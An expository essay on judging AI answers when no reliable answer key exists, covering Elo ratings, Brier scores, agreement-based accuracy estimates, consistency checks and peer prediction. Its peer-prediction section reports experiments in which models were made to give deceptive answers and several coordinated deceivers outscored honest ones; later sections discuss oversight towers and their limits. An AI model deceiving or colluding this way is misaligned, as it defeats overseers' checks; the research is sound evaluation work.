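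Independent checking had not gone far by the end of November. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He thought seven were of interest, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to have possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about those without Lean proofs.

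Outsiders can't yet check other claims. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide whether they believe it. Everyone else has to rely on OpenAI or those physicists until it is published.

Formalising proofs also reveals mistakes made by human mathematicians. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that helps researchers formalise their papers in Lean, found that 5 of the 7 results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another needed some revision, though the repairs left the main results largely intact. It would therefore be surprising if a collection of unformalised proofs had no errors, whoever wrote them.

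### Chess, Go and Elo ratings

Nobody can write a short proof that a given move in the middle of a chess game is best, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply. But players can finish the game and see who wins.

On 10 March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move was one that few professionals would have considered. Commentators thought at first that it might be a mistake, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. A test that counted how many of its moves experts approved of would have marked it down for move 37.

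The win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, since AlphaGo could have won in spite of it. Fluri and colleagues observe that people can easily see whether a program won, but not whether each of its decisions was right. In one of their examples, from a master-level chess game, the superhuman program Leela Chess Zero recommends a move that would let the opponent force checkmate. Results over many games show that a player is strong, but a strong player can still make bad moves.

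To turn results into a measure of skill, chess players use a system devised by the American physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player is *d* points ahead, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
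| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. Suppose a rating can change by at most 20 points. A player who beats somebody rated 200 points above him gains about 15 points, because his expected score was 0.24. If he loses, he drops about 5. The person updating the ratings needs to know who won and how to use the formula, but doesn't need to be able to play chess.

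Ratings can also measure players far stronger than any human. A grandmaster who loses every game to two programs can't tell which is stronger, but the programs can play each other. Suppose program A is rated 400 points above the grandmaster, B is 400 above A, and C is 400 above B. Each step multiplies the odds by ten, so C's expected score against the grandmaster is about 0.999. Unlike the regress of judges, this chain doesn't require A to recognise that B plays well, because the ratings are calculated from the results of their games.

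The formula assumes that one number can describe a player's strength against every opponent, which isn't always true. Fluri and colleagues cite research in which fairly simple strategies designed to exploit particular Go programs beat them, even though no human could beat those programs in normal play.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters don't have opponents in this sense, but events can settle their disagreements. Because forecasts usually take the form of probabilities, one event rarely proves a forecaster right or wrong. A common measure of how well they do is the *Brier score*, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each yes-or-no question, it is

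(probability given to "yes" − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Suppose an AI gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a political scientist gives it 60%. If the bill passes, the AI scores 0.01 and the political scientist 0.16. If it fails, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

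The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event really has probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, her expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second part doesn't depend on what she says, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the chance of rain is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. So she gains nothing by exaggerating or by repeating what her audience already thinks, unlike the yes-men who earned a bonus for matching their supervisor.

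Scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered equally hard questions. Anybody can score close to zero by predicting whether it will snow in Cairo in July. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing contest called ForecastBench, published scores adjusted for difficulty. Its superforecasters, people with outstanding records, scored 0.081, slightly ahead of the best AI it had tested, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101. Far stronger models have appeared since, so this result doesn't show who would win now.

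### Counting disputed answers

When an AI and a person give plain answers, a simpler method is to collect the questions on which they disagree, wait for events to settle them, and count how often each was right. We can leave out the questions on which they agree, because both will be right or both wrong, which favours neither. Shared mistakes therefore can't affect the comparison, although they can affect a test that uses the person's beliefs as its answer key.

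Suppose the person and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI turns out to be right on 65. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The AI would be right on 55 or more about 18% of the time, on 60 or more about 3% of the time, and on 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time. So unless we had strong reasons to favour the person, we should now think the AI is better at questions like these. The chance that it is better isn't necessarily 99.8%, though, because that also depends on how likely we thought it was before.

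If the 100 disputes came from a list of 1,000 questions, the AI's accuracy on the whole list is 3 percentage points higher than the person's, because it got 30 more of the disputed questions right. We can know this without ever learning the answers to the other 900.

The person counting needs no expertise, just as people in Santa Fe will need no astronomy to see Goldman's eclipse. But she has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the 100 questions form 20 groups of five, and the five questions in each group depend on a single event, such as an election. If the AI is right about 13 of the 20 events, it will again have 65 correct answers, but if the two sides were equally good at forecasting, the AI would do at least this well about 13% of the time. She should also fix the list of questions before the answers are known. Otherwise, an AI company could publish only the disputes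 in which its model was right.

When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong. She can also drop the questions where both were wrong and count only those where exactly one side was right. If the AI wins, it did better than the person on these questions, but it might still be wrong about many of them.

### Manheim's objection

This depends on somebody recording the outcome. Manheim argues that people often don't, and that we may therefore fail to notice when AI becomes superhuman. He imagines researchers in 1970 who want to measure the progress of chess programs and ask grandmasters to grade the moves. Mac Hack VI, a program of the time, could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. The grades would have ranked programs sensibly for decades. By the late 1990s they would have started to become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred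 were no longer always the winning ones. About ten years later, when every serious program played better than the best humans, the grades would have been meaningless.

Researchers who relied on the grandmasters' grades would have had no obvious warning that a program had overtaken its graders, because it would have lost marks for its best moves. In chess, people could look at who won, but many tests of AI in medicine still resemble those grades: the AI gets a point if its diagnosis matches the one that doctors gave.

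Suppose an AI reports cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any. The test counts this as a mistake. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the AI may have been right, and a clerk could find the later diagnosis in the patient's records. But Manheim doubts that anybody will look. The problem is partly money and habit, and a hospital could solve it by following up every disputed scan. It would also need to follow up similar patients whom the AI had cleared, since some of them will develop cancer too.

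Treatment recommendations are harder to check than diagnoses. A patient's cancer will usually grow whether or not the doctors believe the AI's diagnosis, but a treatment has no effect on patients who never receive it. Suppose the AI and the doctors recommend different treatments for 200 patients, and every patient gets the doctors' treatment. 120 recover. With the AI's treatment, 160 would have recovered, but the hospital has no record of that. Its records show only 200 cases in which the AI recommended something the doctors considered wrong. Fluri and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the courts. If a suspect is kept in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would have committed another crime if released.

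Medicine usually solves this with a randomised trial. If the hospital had tossed a coin to choose the treatment for each of the 200 patients, it could have expected about 80 of every 100 to recover on the AI's treatment and 60 of every 100 on the doctors'. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, and the person comparing the numbers wouldn't need to understand why either treatment worked.

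But a hospital won't run the trial unless its doctors think the AI's treatment might be reasonable. They are right to be careful, since most strange recommendations are probably bad and testing them could kill patients. So which trials take place still depends on human beliefs, even though the trial was supposed to judge the AI without relying on them. This is the strongest part of Manheim's case. An AI could be superhuman at choosing treatments, and the better it was, the more of its advice might look too odd to test.

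Experts do sometimes accept ideas that first seemed strange to them. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, suspected a bacterium and found it hard to convince them. In 1984 he drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. Trials later showed that killing the bacterium cured many ulcers, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. But Marshall was willing to experiment on himself, and most doctors still took years to accept the idea.

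Doctors can test an AI's strange recommendations more safely if they check its predictions first. The AI could predict tomorrow's blood test results, or which patients will return to hospital within a month, while the doctors carry on as before. If it kept beating them on disputed predictions, they would have a good reason to try some of its odder suggestions, starting with ones that are easy to reverse. Success at prediction doesn't guarantee good treatment recommendations, because a system can predict what will happen under ordinary care without knowing what would happen under a different kind. The doctors would still need a trial, but the AI's record could persuade them to run it.

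Manheim also argues that we may learn that an AI is better than people without learning how much better. He thinks driverless cars are already safer than human drivers. But they have to obey speed limits, so their accident records can't show whether they would still be safe at speeds no human could handle.

### Slow outcomes and the choice of what to count

Even when an outcome will eventually settle a dispute, it may come too late. If an AI and a group of economists disagree about what effect a tax will have after ten years, testers must wait ten years to see who was right, and by then nobody will be using that AI. Testers can't just ask about past events instead, because the model may have read what happened. They can use a model trained before those events, but then they are testing an older model than the one they care about.

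They can look at quicker outcomes, such as what the tax does to prices in its first three months. A model that is good at three-month forecasts may also be good at ten-year ones, but properly checking that would take ten years.

Outcomes that can be measured quickly have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. An American trial then found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but that patients who took them were more likely to die. A hospital that settled disputes by counting irregular heartbeats instead of deaths would have wrongly sided with an AI that recommended the drugs.

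The rules of chess define winning, but in medicine people have to decide how to weigh an extra year of life against a year of severe side effects, and no outcome can settle that. They don't have to be more intelligent than the AI to make the choice, but they should make it before they see the results, because a hospital that compares its doctors with an AI on twenty measures will probably find one on which the doctors did better.

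## Can accuracy be estimated when nobody has the answer key?

If testers never learn the outcome, or learn it too late, they may have only the answers from the AI and a few people. Those answers still give some information about who is accurate, because two correct answers to a yes-or-no question must match. How much testers can learn from this depends on what they are willing to assume.

Suppose two teachers mark the same 100 essays as pass or fail and differ on 30 of them. On each of those 30, exactly one teacher is wrong, so they made at least 30 mistakes between them. At least one teacher must therefore have made 15 or more mistakes, which means that teacher is at most 85% accurate. We can work this out without reading the essays, but we can't tell which teacher it is, and both could be much worse. If they had agreed on all 100 essays, we would have learned nothing about their accuracy,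 since they could both be right every time or both wrong every time.

Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) builds a warning system on this difference between agreement and disagreement. The system can work even if we know only how often each grader gives each mark. Suppose one teacher fails only 10 of the 100 essays and the other passes only 20. The lenient teacher can catch more than half of the essays that deserve to fail only if there are fewer than 20 of them. The strict teacher can recognise more than half of the essays that deserve to pass only if there are fewer than 40 of them. Both can't be true, because the two groups must add up to 100. So whatever the right marks are, at least one teacher misgrades half or more of one group.

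Corrada-Emmanuel applied the method to 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators had each judged which answer was better or called it a tie. GPT-4 preferred the second answer 18 times, and the creators preferred it 10 times. The 25 correct verdicts could be divided among the three labels in 351 ways, and in none of them could both graders be more than 46% accurate on every label. At least one grader was therefore unreliable on at least one label, though the method could not identify which grader or which label. Separate evidence confirmed a problem, since GPT-4 recognised at most one of the seven pairs that a majority of human experts considered tied.

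Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) points out that an answer key can go through the same test as if it were one more grader. If two AI graders agree closely with each other and differ sharply from the key, either they or the key must be wrong on many questions. If all three make the same mistakes, the test raises no alarm. The human experts on this benchmark agreed about 80% of the time, and two experts who differ on 20% of questions can't both be more than 90% accurate.

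### Three judges and some algebra

With a third judge and a few assumptions, we can estimate everyone's accuracy. Suppose two radiologists, Ann and Ben, and an AI each say whether there is a tumour on the same large set of scans. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the scans, Ann and the AI on 86%, and Ben and the AI on 77%. We assume that

- their mistakes are independent, so learning that Ann is wrong about a scan tells us nothing about whether Ben is;
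- each of them is right more often than wrong;
- each is equally accurate on scans with a tumour and scans without one.

Let *a* be Ann's accuracy and *b* Ben's. By the match-rate formula for two options, they agree on *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the scans, and they differ on the rest. So the share of scans on which they agree, minus the share on which they differ, is

2(*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

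We can call 2*a* − 1 Ann's *lead*, because it is the share of scans she gets right minus the share she gets wrong. Ann and Ben agree on 74% and differ on 26%, so their leads multiply to 0.48. The same subtraction gives 0.72 for Ann and the AI, and 0.54 for Ben and the AI. To find Ann's lead, we multiply the two results that involve her and divide by the one that doesn't:

(Ann's lead)² = 0.48 × 0.72 / 0.54 = 0.64.

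Her lead is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 95% for the AI. If a hospital had used Ann's answers as its key, the AI would have scored 86%, or 77% with Ben's. Together, the three sets of answers show that the AI is more accurate than either Ann or Ben, even though nobody has confirmed any of the diagnoses.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. If Ann, Ben and the AI were right on only 10%, 20% and 5% of the scans, they would agree with one another exactly as often. We can rule this out only by assuming they do better than chance. That assumption is usually safe for doctors, but less safe on questions chosen because they fool people.

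Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method of this kind in 1979, for doctors who assess the same patients. They dropped the assumption that a doctor is equally accurate on every label. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's answers, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor mistakes one label for another. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to doctors who now seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

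In 1986, the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder used almost the same algebra in their *cultural consensus theory* to estimate how well people know their own culture when the researcher doesn't know the answers. Informants who know more agree more often, and after a correction for guessing, the agreement between two of them equals the product of their levels of knowledge. A belief that everyone in a village shares about what is polite there is close to correct by definition, but everyone can share a wrong belief about tumours.

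### When the judges share their mistakes

Suppose Ann and Ben trained at the same hospital and learned to overlook the same kind of tumour. Their accuracy is still 90% and 80%, but they now make mistakes on many of the same scans and agree on 85% of all scans. The AI's mistakes are still independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them as often as before. The algebra now gives badly wrong estimates of accuracy.

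| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 98% |
| Ben | 80% | 86% |
| AI | 95% | 87% |

The method treats Ann and Ben's extra agreement as evidence that they are both accurate, and the AI looks worse because it doesn't share their mistakes. This is the same circular reasoning as before, except that the AI is marked down for disagreeing with a shared belief instead of one judge's belief.

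With only three judges, we would have no warning that they shared mistakes, because we can usually find three accuracies that fit the three agreement rates. A fourth judge gives six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so we can check whether the rates are consistent with independent mistakes. Suppose we add a second AI that agrees with Ann on 78% of the scans, with Ben on 71% and with the first AI on about 82%. If everyone's mistakes were independent, the product of the two pairs' results would be the same however we split the four judges into pairs. Here it is 0.30 for two of the splits but 0.44 when we pair Ann with Ben and the two AIs with each other, so some of the judges are sharing mistakes.

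Unfortunately, two quite different explanations fit these six rates equally well.

| | Accuracy if Ann and Ben share mistakes | Accuracy if the AIs share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 98% |
| Ben | 80% | 86% |
| First AI | 95% | 87% |
| Second AI | 85% | 79% |

A few independent checks would help us choose between the explanations, but adding more AIs like these wouldn't. Ann and the first AI disagree on 14% of the scans. Suppose biopsies settled 20 of those disputes. We would expect the first AI to be right on about 14 if the humans share mistakes, and on about 2 if the AIs do.

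Judges can have correlated errors even if they have never met, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three judges are always right on the easy half of a test and independently right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each judge is 80% accurate, but each pair agrees on 76% of the questions, and estimating accuracy from that agreement as if their errors were independent gives 86% for each judge.

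Language models have further reasons to make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For questions with four options, the figure would be a third if mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong ones. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Shared mistakes affect the algebra in the same way whatever their cause, though some may be harmless because a question can have one especially tempting wrong answer.

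Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They too found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. So agreement among five leading models may be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources, as with the followers of Goldman's guru.

### A ceiling for people and a floor for the AI

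Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, looked for a method that tolerates some shared mistakes. They calculate the highest accuracy the average human annotator could have and the lowest the AI could have, rather than estimating each judge's accuracy. If the AI's lowest possible accuracy is above the average annotator's highest, the AI must be more accurate than the average annotator.

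The human ceiling is the square root of the average agreement between annotators. Two annotators always agree when both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one of them is right about a question, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right. Then two annotators with accuracies *a* and *b* are both right on at least a fraction *ab* of the questions, so they agree at least that often. If annotators agree 81% of the time on average, their average accuracy is at most 90%. Shared mistakes increase agreement and so raise the ceiling, which makes it harder for the AI to pass, whereas errors in the algebra with three judges could favour either side.

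Xu and colleagues set a floor on the AI's accuracy by pooling the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote, and counting how often the AI matches them. Some matches may be shared mistakes, and the AI may be right on some questions where it disagrees with the pool. They assume that where the pool is wrong, the AI is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the pool's mistake. The AI then has at least as many correct answers among the mismatches as shared mistakes among the matches, so its match rate can't exceed its accuracy.

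They applied this to two collections of English sentences. For SST, three people had rated how positive or negative sentences from film reviews were. For SNLI, five people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither.

| Test | Ceiling for the average annotator | Best model's match rate |
|---|---|---|
| SST, two labels | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| SST, five labels | 79.0% | 59.1% |
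| SNLI | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The best model scored above the ceiling on two of the three tests. These models date from 2020 and are far weaker than today's. "Superhuman" here means better than the average paid annotator, not the best humans.

The margins are small, so Xu and colleagues also calculated how confident one could be that they were not due to the choice of test sentences. Their confidence was 99.99% for the best model on SNLI, which has 10,000 test sentences, but only 62% for the best model on the two-label version of SST, which has 1,821.

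But these figures use a lower ceiling than the table does. When Xu and colleagues averaged agreement for the table, they included each annotator's perfect agreement with herself, which raises the result. They left self-agreement out of the confidence figures. Leaving it out makes little difference with many annotators, but with few it can put the ceiling too low. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, they agree on 50% of the questions, and the ceiling without self-agreement is 71%, although their average accuracy is 75%. With the table's higher ceiling, the confidence for SNLI falls to roughly 70%.

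Neither figure allows for the possibility that the assumptions are false. Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions with ten annotators and 100 images of coloured shapes for which the correct answers were known, and the assumptions held. When the pooled answer about the most common shape was wrong, the better of their two models was right 89% of the time. However, these models had learned to find the shapes in computer-generated images, whereas models for SST and SNLI usually learn from people's labels and could well pick up their mistakes, as with the question about shower gel. If a model repeats the pool's mistakes more often than it corrects them, its match rate is higher than its accuracy and the floor is too high. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few correct answers wherever possible to test the assumptions.

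The method can also fail to recognise a perfect AI, because such an AI matches the pooled labels only as often as they are right. Its floor therefore can't exceed the pool's accuracy. Suppose three annotators are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of the questions, which gives a ceiling of 89%. A majority vote is right on about 90%, so a perfect AI would just pass. If they share many mistakes and any two agree on 90%, the ceiling rises to 97%, but the majority can be right on at most 85%, so a perfect AI would fall at least 12 points short. Failing is therefore weak evidence that an AI is not superhuman, especially when the annotators agree a lot.

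### Checking an AI against itself

Testers who have no other judges can still compare an AI's answers with one another. Fluri and colleagues look for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers themselves. Suppose an AI gives White a 60% chance of winning a chess position, then gives Black an 80% chance after we swap the colours and the players' positions. Even a beginner who could never judge the position can see that at least one estimate is off by 10 percentage points or more, whatever the true chance is.

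Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On 400,000 positions from a database of games, swapping the colours changed its rating by more than 0.25 in about 0.01% of cases. It did worse on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board also should not affect who wins. The ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Letting the program search eight times as many positions removed most of the failures but not all.

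For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used rules such as these:

- the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%;
- rewording a question shouldn't change the answer;
- the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall over time;
- the probability of two events both happening must be the same whichever one we start from.

GPT-4, then a leading model, seriously broke the first rule on 11% of the questions, the second on 12.5%, the third on 16% and the fourth on 59%. Fluri and colleagues then told it to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations of the first rule fell to 3%, but violations of the second and fourth became slightly more common. Developers can likewise train a model to pass the checks they have thought of, but it may remain just as inconsistent elsewhere.

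In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to release 1,560 suspects on bail. For 78 of them, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Lawyers might disagree about whether a particular suspect should get bail, but hardly any would think that an extra crime is a reason to grant it. Another model judged whether the facts of a case showed a violation of human rights. In half the cases where it had found no violation, its answer changed when the researchers reworded the fact it had given the most weight.

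Models that pass such checks may still be wrong about everything. A chess program that calls every position a draw would pass every test involving mirrored boards. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance, whatever else happens, would satisfy the rules about opposites, rewording and pairs of events. A human simulator could be as consistent as the mistaken people it imitates. Fluri and colleagues accept that passing simple checks doesn't justify complete trust, and they think stronger models' mistakes may become so rare that testers will have to search for them deliberately.

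An inconsistency also doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it does show where to look, and it doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the answer. The tester only needs to know that the two questions are related as the rule requires, which isn't always obvious. Two wordings of a forecasting question may describe slightly different events, so Fluri and colleagues had people check them by hand.

### Asking people what others will say

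We can also learn more from several judges by asking each how the others will answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because it is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes and 35% say no. Those who say yes expect most people to agree with them. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, since they can see why somebody would make the mistake. On average, the group might predict 75% yes and 25% no. "No" is then more common than people predicted, so Prelec and colleagues choose it as the *surprisingly popular* answer. On questions about subjects such as state capitals, art prices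 and skin lesions, this method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method works only if some people know the answer and realise that others don't. Somebody who understands why a circle rolling around another makes an extra turn can probably guess that most people will miss it. But the method can also favour a false answer, because people with eccentric beliefs may know that they are in a minority. If 2% of a group believe the Moon landings were fake and the group predicts 1%, the false answer is surprisingly popular.

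In 2004, Prelec proposed a related way of paying people for honest answers. Economists call such schemes *peer prediction* because they reward a person according to how her answer relates to other people's. Qiu and colleagues (2026) adapted one of these schemes for language models.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, which may be much smaller, estimates how probable one participant's answer is.
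3. It makes the estimate again after reading a second participant's answer.
4. The second participant earns the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
5. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores.

If an answer raises the probability the small model assigns to another answer from 10% to 40%, the participant who gave it gains log 4, or about 1.4 points. If the probability falls to 5%, the participant loses about 0.7 points. The small model only has to predict text, which it can do better when given a helpful answer, so it doesn't need to determine which answer is correct.

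This should reward knowledge as well as agreement. Someone who has solved a difficult problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but their wrong answers are less useful for predicting her answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives anyone a higher average reward. Because real models have different beliefs, the researchers also prove an approximate version for large groups of participants and predictors whose beliefs come from the same population.

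The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that supplied the probabilities was about sixty times smaller. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

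Surprisingly, peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the gap in size between the models widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the small model to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from a witness, so an honest witness and a liar affect her predictions about equally. The witness's honesty makes more difference when she can't work out the answer and has to depend on the testimony.

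However, a score that detects deception may not detect mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues compared individual scores with whether the answers were correct, the correlation was 0.19 for a predictor with half a billion parameters. For predictors with 3 billion and 7 billion, it was slightly negative, so correct answers tended to score lower. Results also varied by subject. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each field, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They sensibly suggest choosing the predictor by trying several on tasks with known answers, though this still requires a small answer key.

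The method is also vulnerable to participants who mislead in the same way. Qiu and colleagues used four copies of one model and instructed some of them to deceive. With a predictor of similar size, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored better. With a much smaller predictor, the honest copies still scored better when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three were deceptive. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that lying doesn't benefit a participant if the others are honest. Several models that had learned the same false belief from their training data could look much like the deceivers without trying to mislead anyone.

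### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to get a model to produce the answer key itself. They start with a model that has learned only from text, and a list of claims such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set is

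α × (sum of the logs of each label's probability, given all the other labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a number that sets the balance between the two parts.

The model estimates the probability of each label from the other labeled examples. If the labels follow mathematical correctness, the examples share a pattern, and the model gives each label a fairly high probability. Random labels have no pattern, so they score badly. Labeling every claim true would be very predictable, so the score also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true.

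There are far too many sets of labels to try them all. The search typically starts with eight claims labelled at random. It then picks another claim, gives it the most likely label according to the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if the score gets worse, so it doesn't get stuck. It can also correct earlier labels later.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on an answer key. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.0% with the model's own labels and 78.1% with the key. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it was 90.9% with the model's labels and 92.0% with the key. On a test of which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0% with the model's labels and 65.5% with labels from individual people.

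In the test most relevant to superhuman AI, a model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could score the answers without relying on a judge's opinion. Five people averaged about 60%. The model reached 80% after training on its own labels, about the same as after training on the correct labels. A model trained on the people's labels did much worse. So the model already had an ability that training on human labels would have hidden.

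Even if nobody labels the new questions, a model trained on text has already learned from an enormous number of human judgements. For this reason, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which develops a theory of such methods, describes the process as semi-supervised. It argues that a model trained on the largest available body of data is the best practical guide to which sets of answers are plausible. But if that data contains a popular mistake, a set of answers that includes the mistake may also look plausible.

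Wen and colleagues also show that the method can find only ideas already prominent in the model. They made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the task suggested that the sun mattered. This failure was easy to predict, but it would be more worrying if the model found another coherent idea instead, such as what most people believe.

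Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods for this problem. In place of internal coherence maximization, they used a procedure that needs less computation, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. In one test, they added a character to each mathematics problem who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The methods became less accurate because some of the labels followed the character's opinion. In another test, the models had to say whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

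Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly every example was correct, and sets that mixed mathematics with political claims that have no agreed answer. None of the methods did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several sets of predictions sometimes helped, but not reliably. The same was true of adding easy questions with known answers, which can teach the model that the labels mean "true" and not "popular" or "left-wing". But a human simulator would get most of the easy questions right too.

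## Can AI help a weaker judge without starting a new regress?

People who can't judge an answer could ask a second AI to mark it, or have two AIs argue about it. They could also train a strong AI on answers that are only partly right and hope it learns to give better ones. If premise 5 is true, such help won't work, because somebody would have to judge the helper just as they had to judge the original AI.

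### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016) gives the most general form of this objection in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. He defines a *verifier* as an agent that can check a proof step by step, such as a mathematician, the whole mathematical profession, a computer program or a hypothetical superintelligent AI. Any of these can make a mistake, so each needs another to check it, as in the regress of judges, until we run out of verifiers. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because the fault that makes it unreliable may also make it report that it is reliable. Yampolskiy thinks the same problem affects software, including AI.

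He says checking never gives a complete guarantee, but he accepts that more of it brings an "asymptotically increasing probability of correctness". He also cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Suppose a third of all proofs are faulty, and each checker independently misses a faulty proof 20% of the time but never rejects a sound one. If one checker approves a proof, the probability that it is faulty falls from 33% to 9%. A second approval lowers it to 2%, and a third to 0.4%.

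This assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. If one faulty proof in twenty contains a mistake that everybody trained in the field overlooks, adding more checkers with that training cannot bring the probability below about 2.4%. A checker that makes different mistakes, such as a computer program, may then be more useful than a cleverer mathematician.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims to prove that a regress of supervisors never ends. The paper starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no computer program can decide, for every program it might be given, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless every program has the property or none does. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to AI systems that rewrite their own code, and concludes that no algorithm can always tell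 in advance whether the next revision will keep a safe system safe.

He then imagines a tower in which one AI supervises the AI we care about, another supervises the supervisor, and so on. He assumes that

- each supervisor is able to run any computation;
- each supervisor keeps rewriting itself;
- some of these revisions could stop it from working properly.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can certify in advance that the top supervisor will keep working, and every certificate lower down depends on that supervisor. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. He argues that a simpler supervisor would also fail, because it could inspect only part of an AI's behaviour and the AI could misbehave in the rest.

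Even if the proof is right, it only rules out a guarantee that covers every situation and every future revision. Gumbau Mezquita says it doesn't show that such systems are unsafe. His assumptions also leave out some useful judges. Lean's kernel, for example, doesn't rewrite itself, and it only has to check each proof it is given, not predict everything the proof's author might write.

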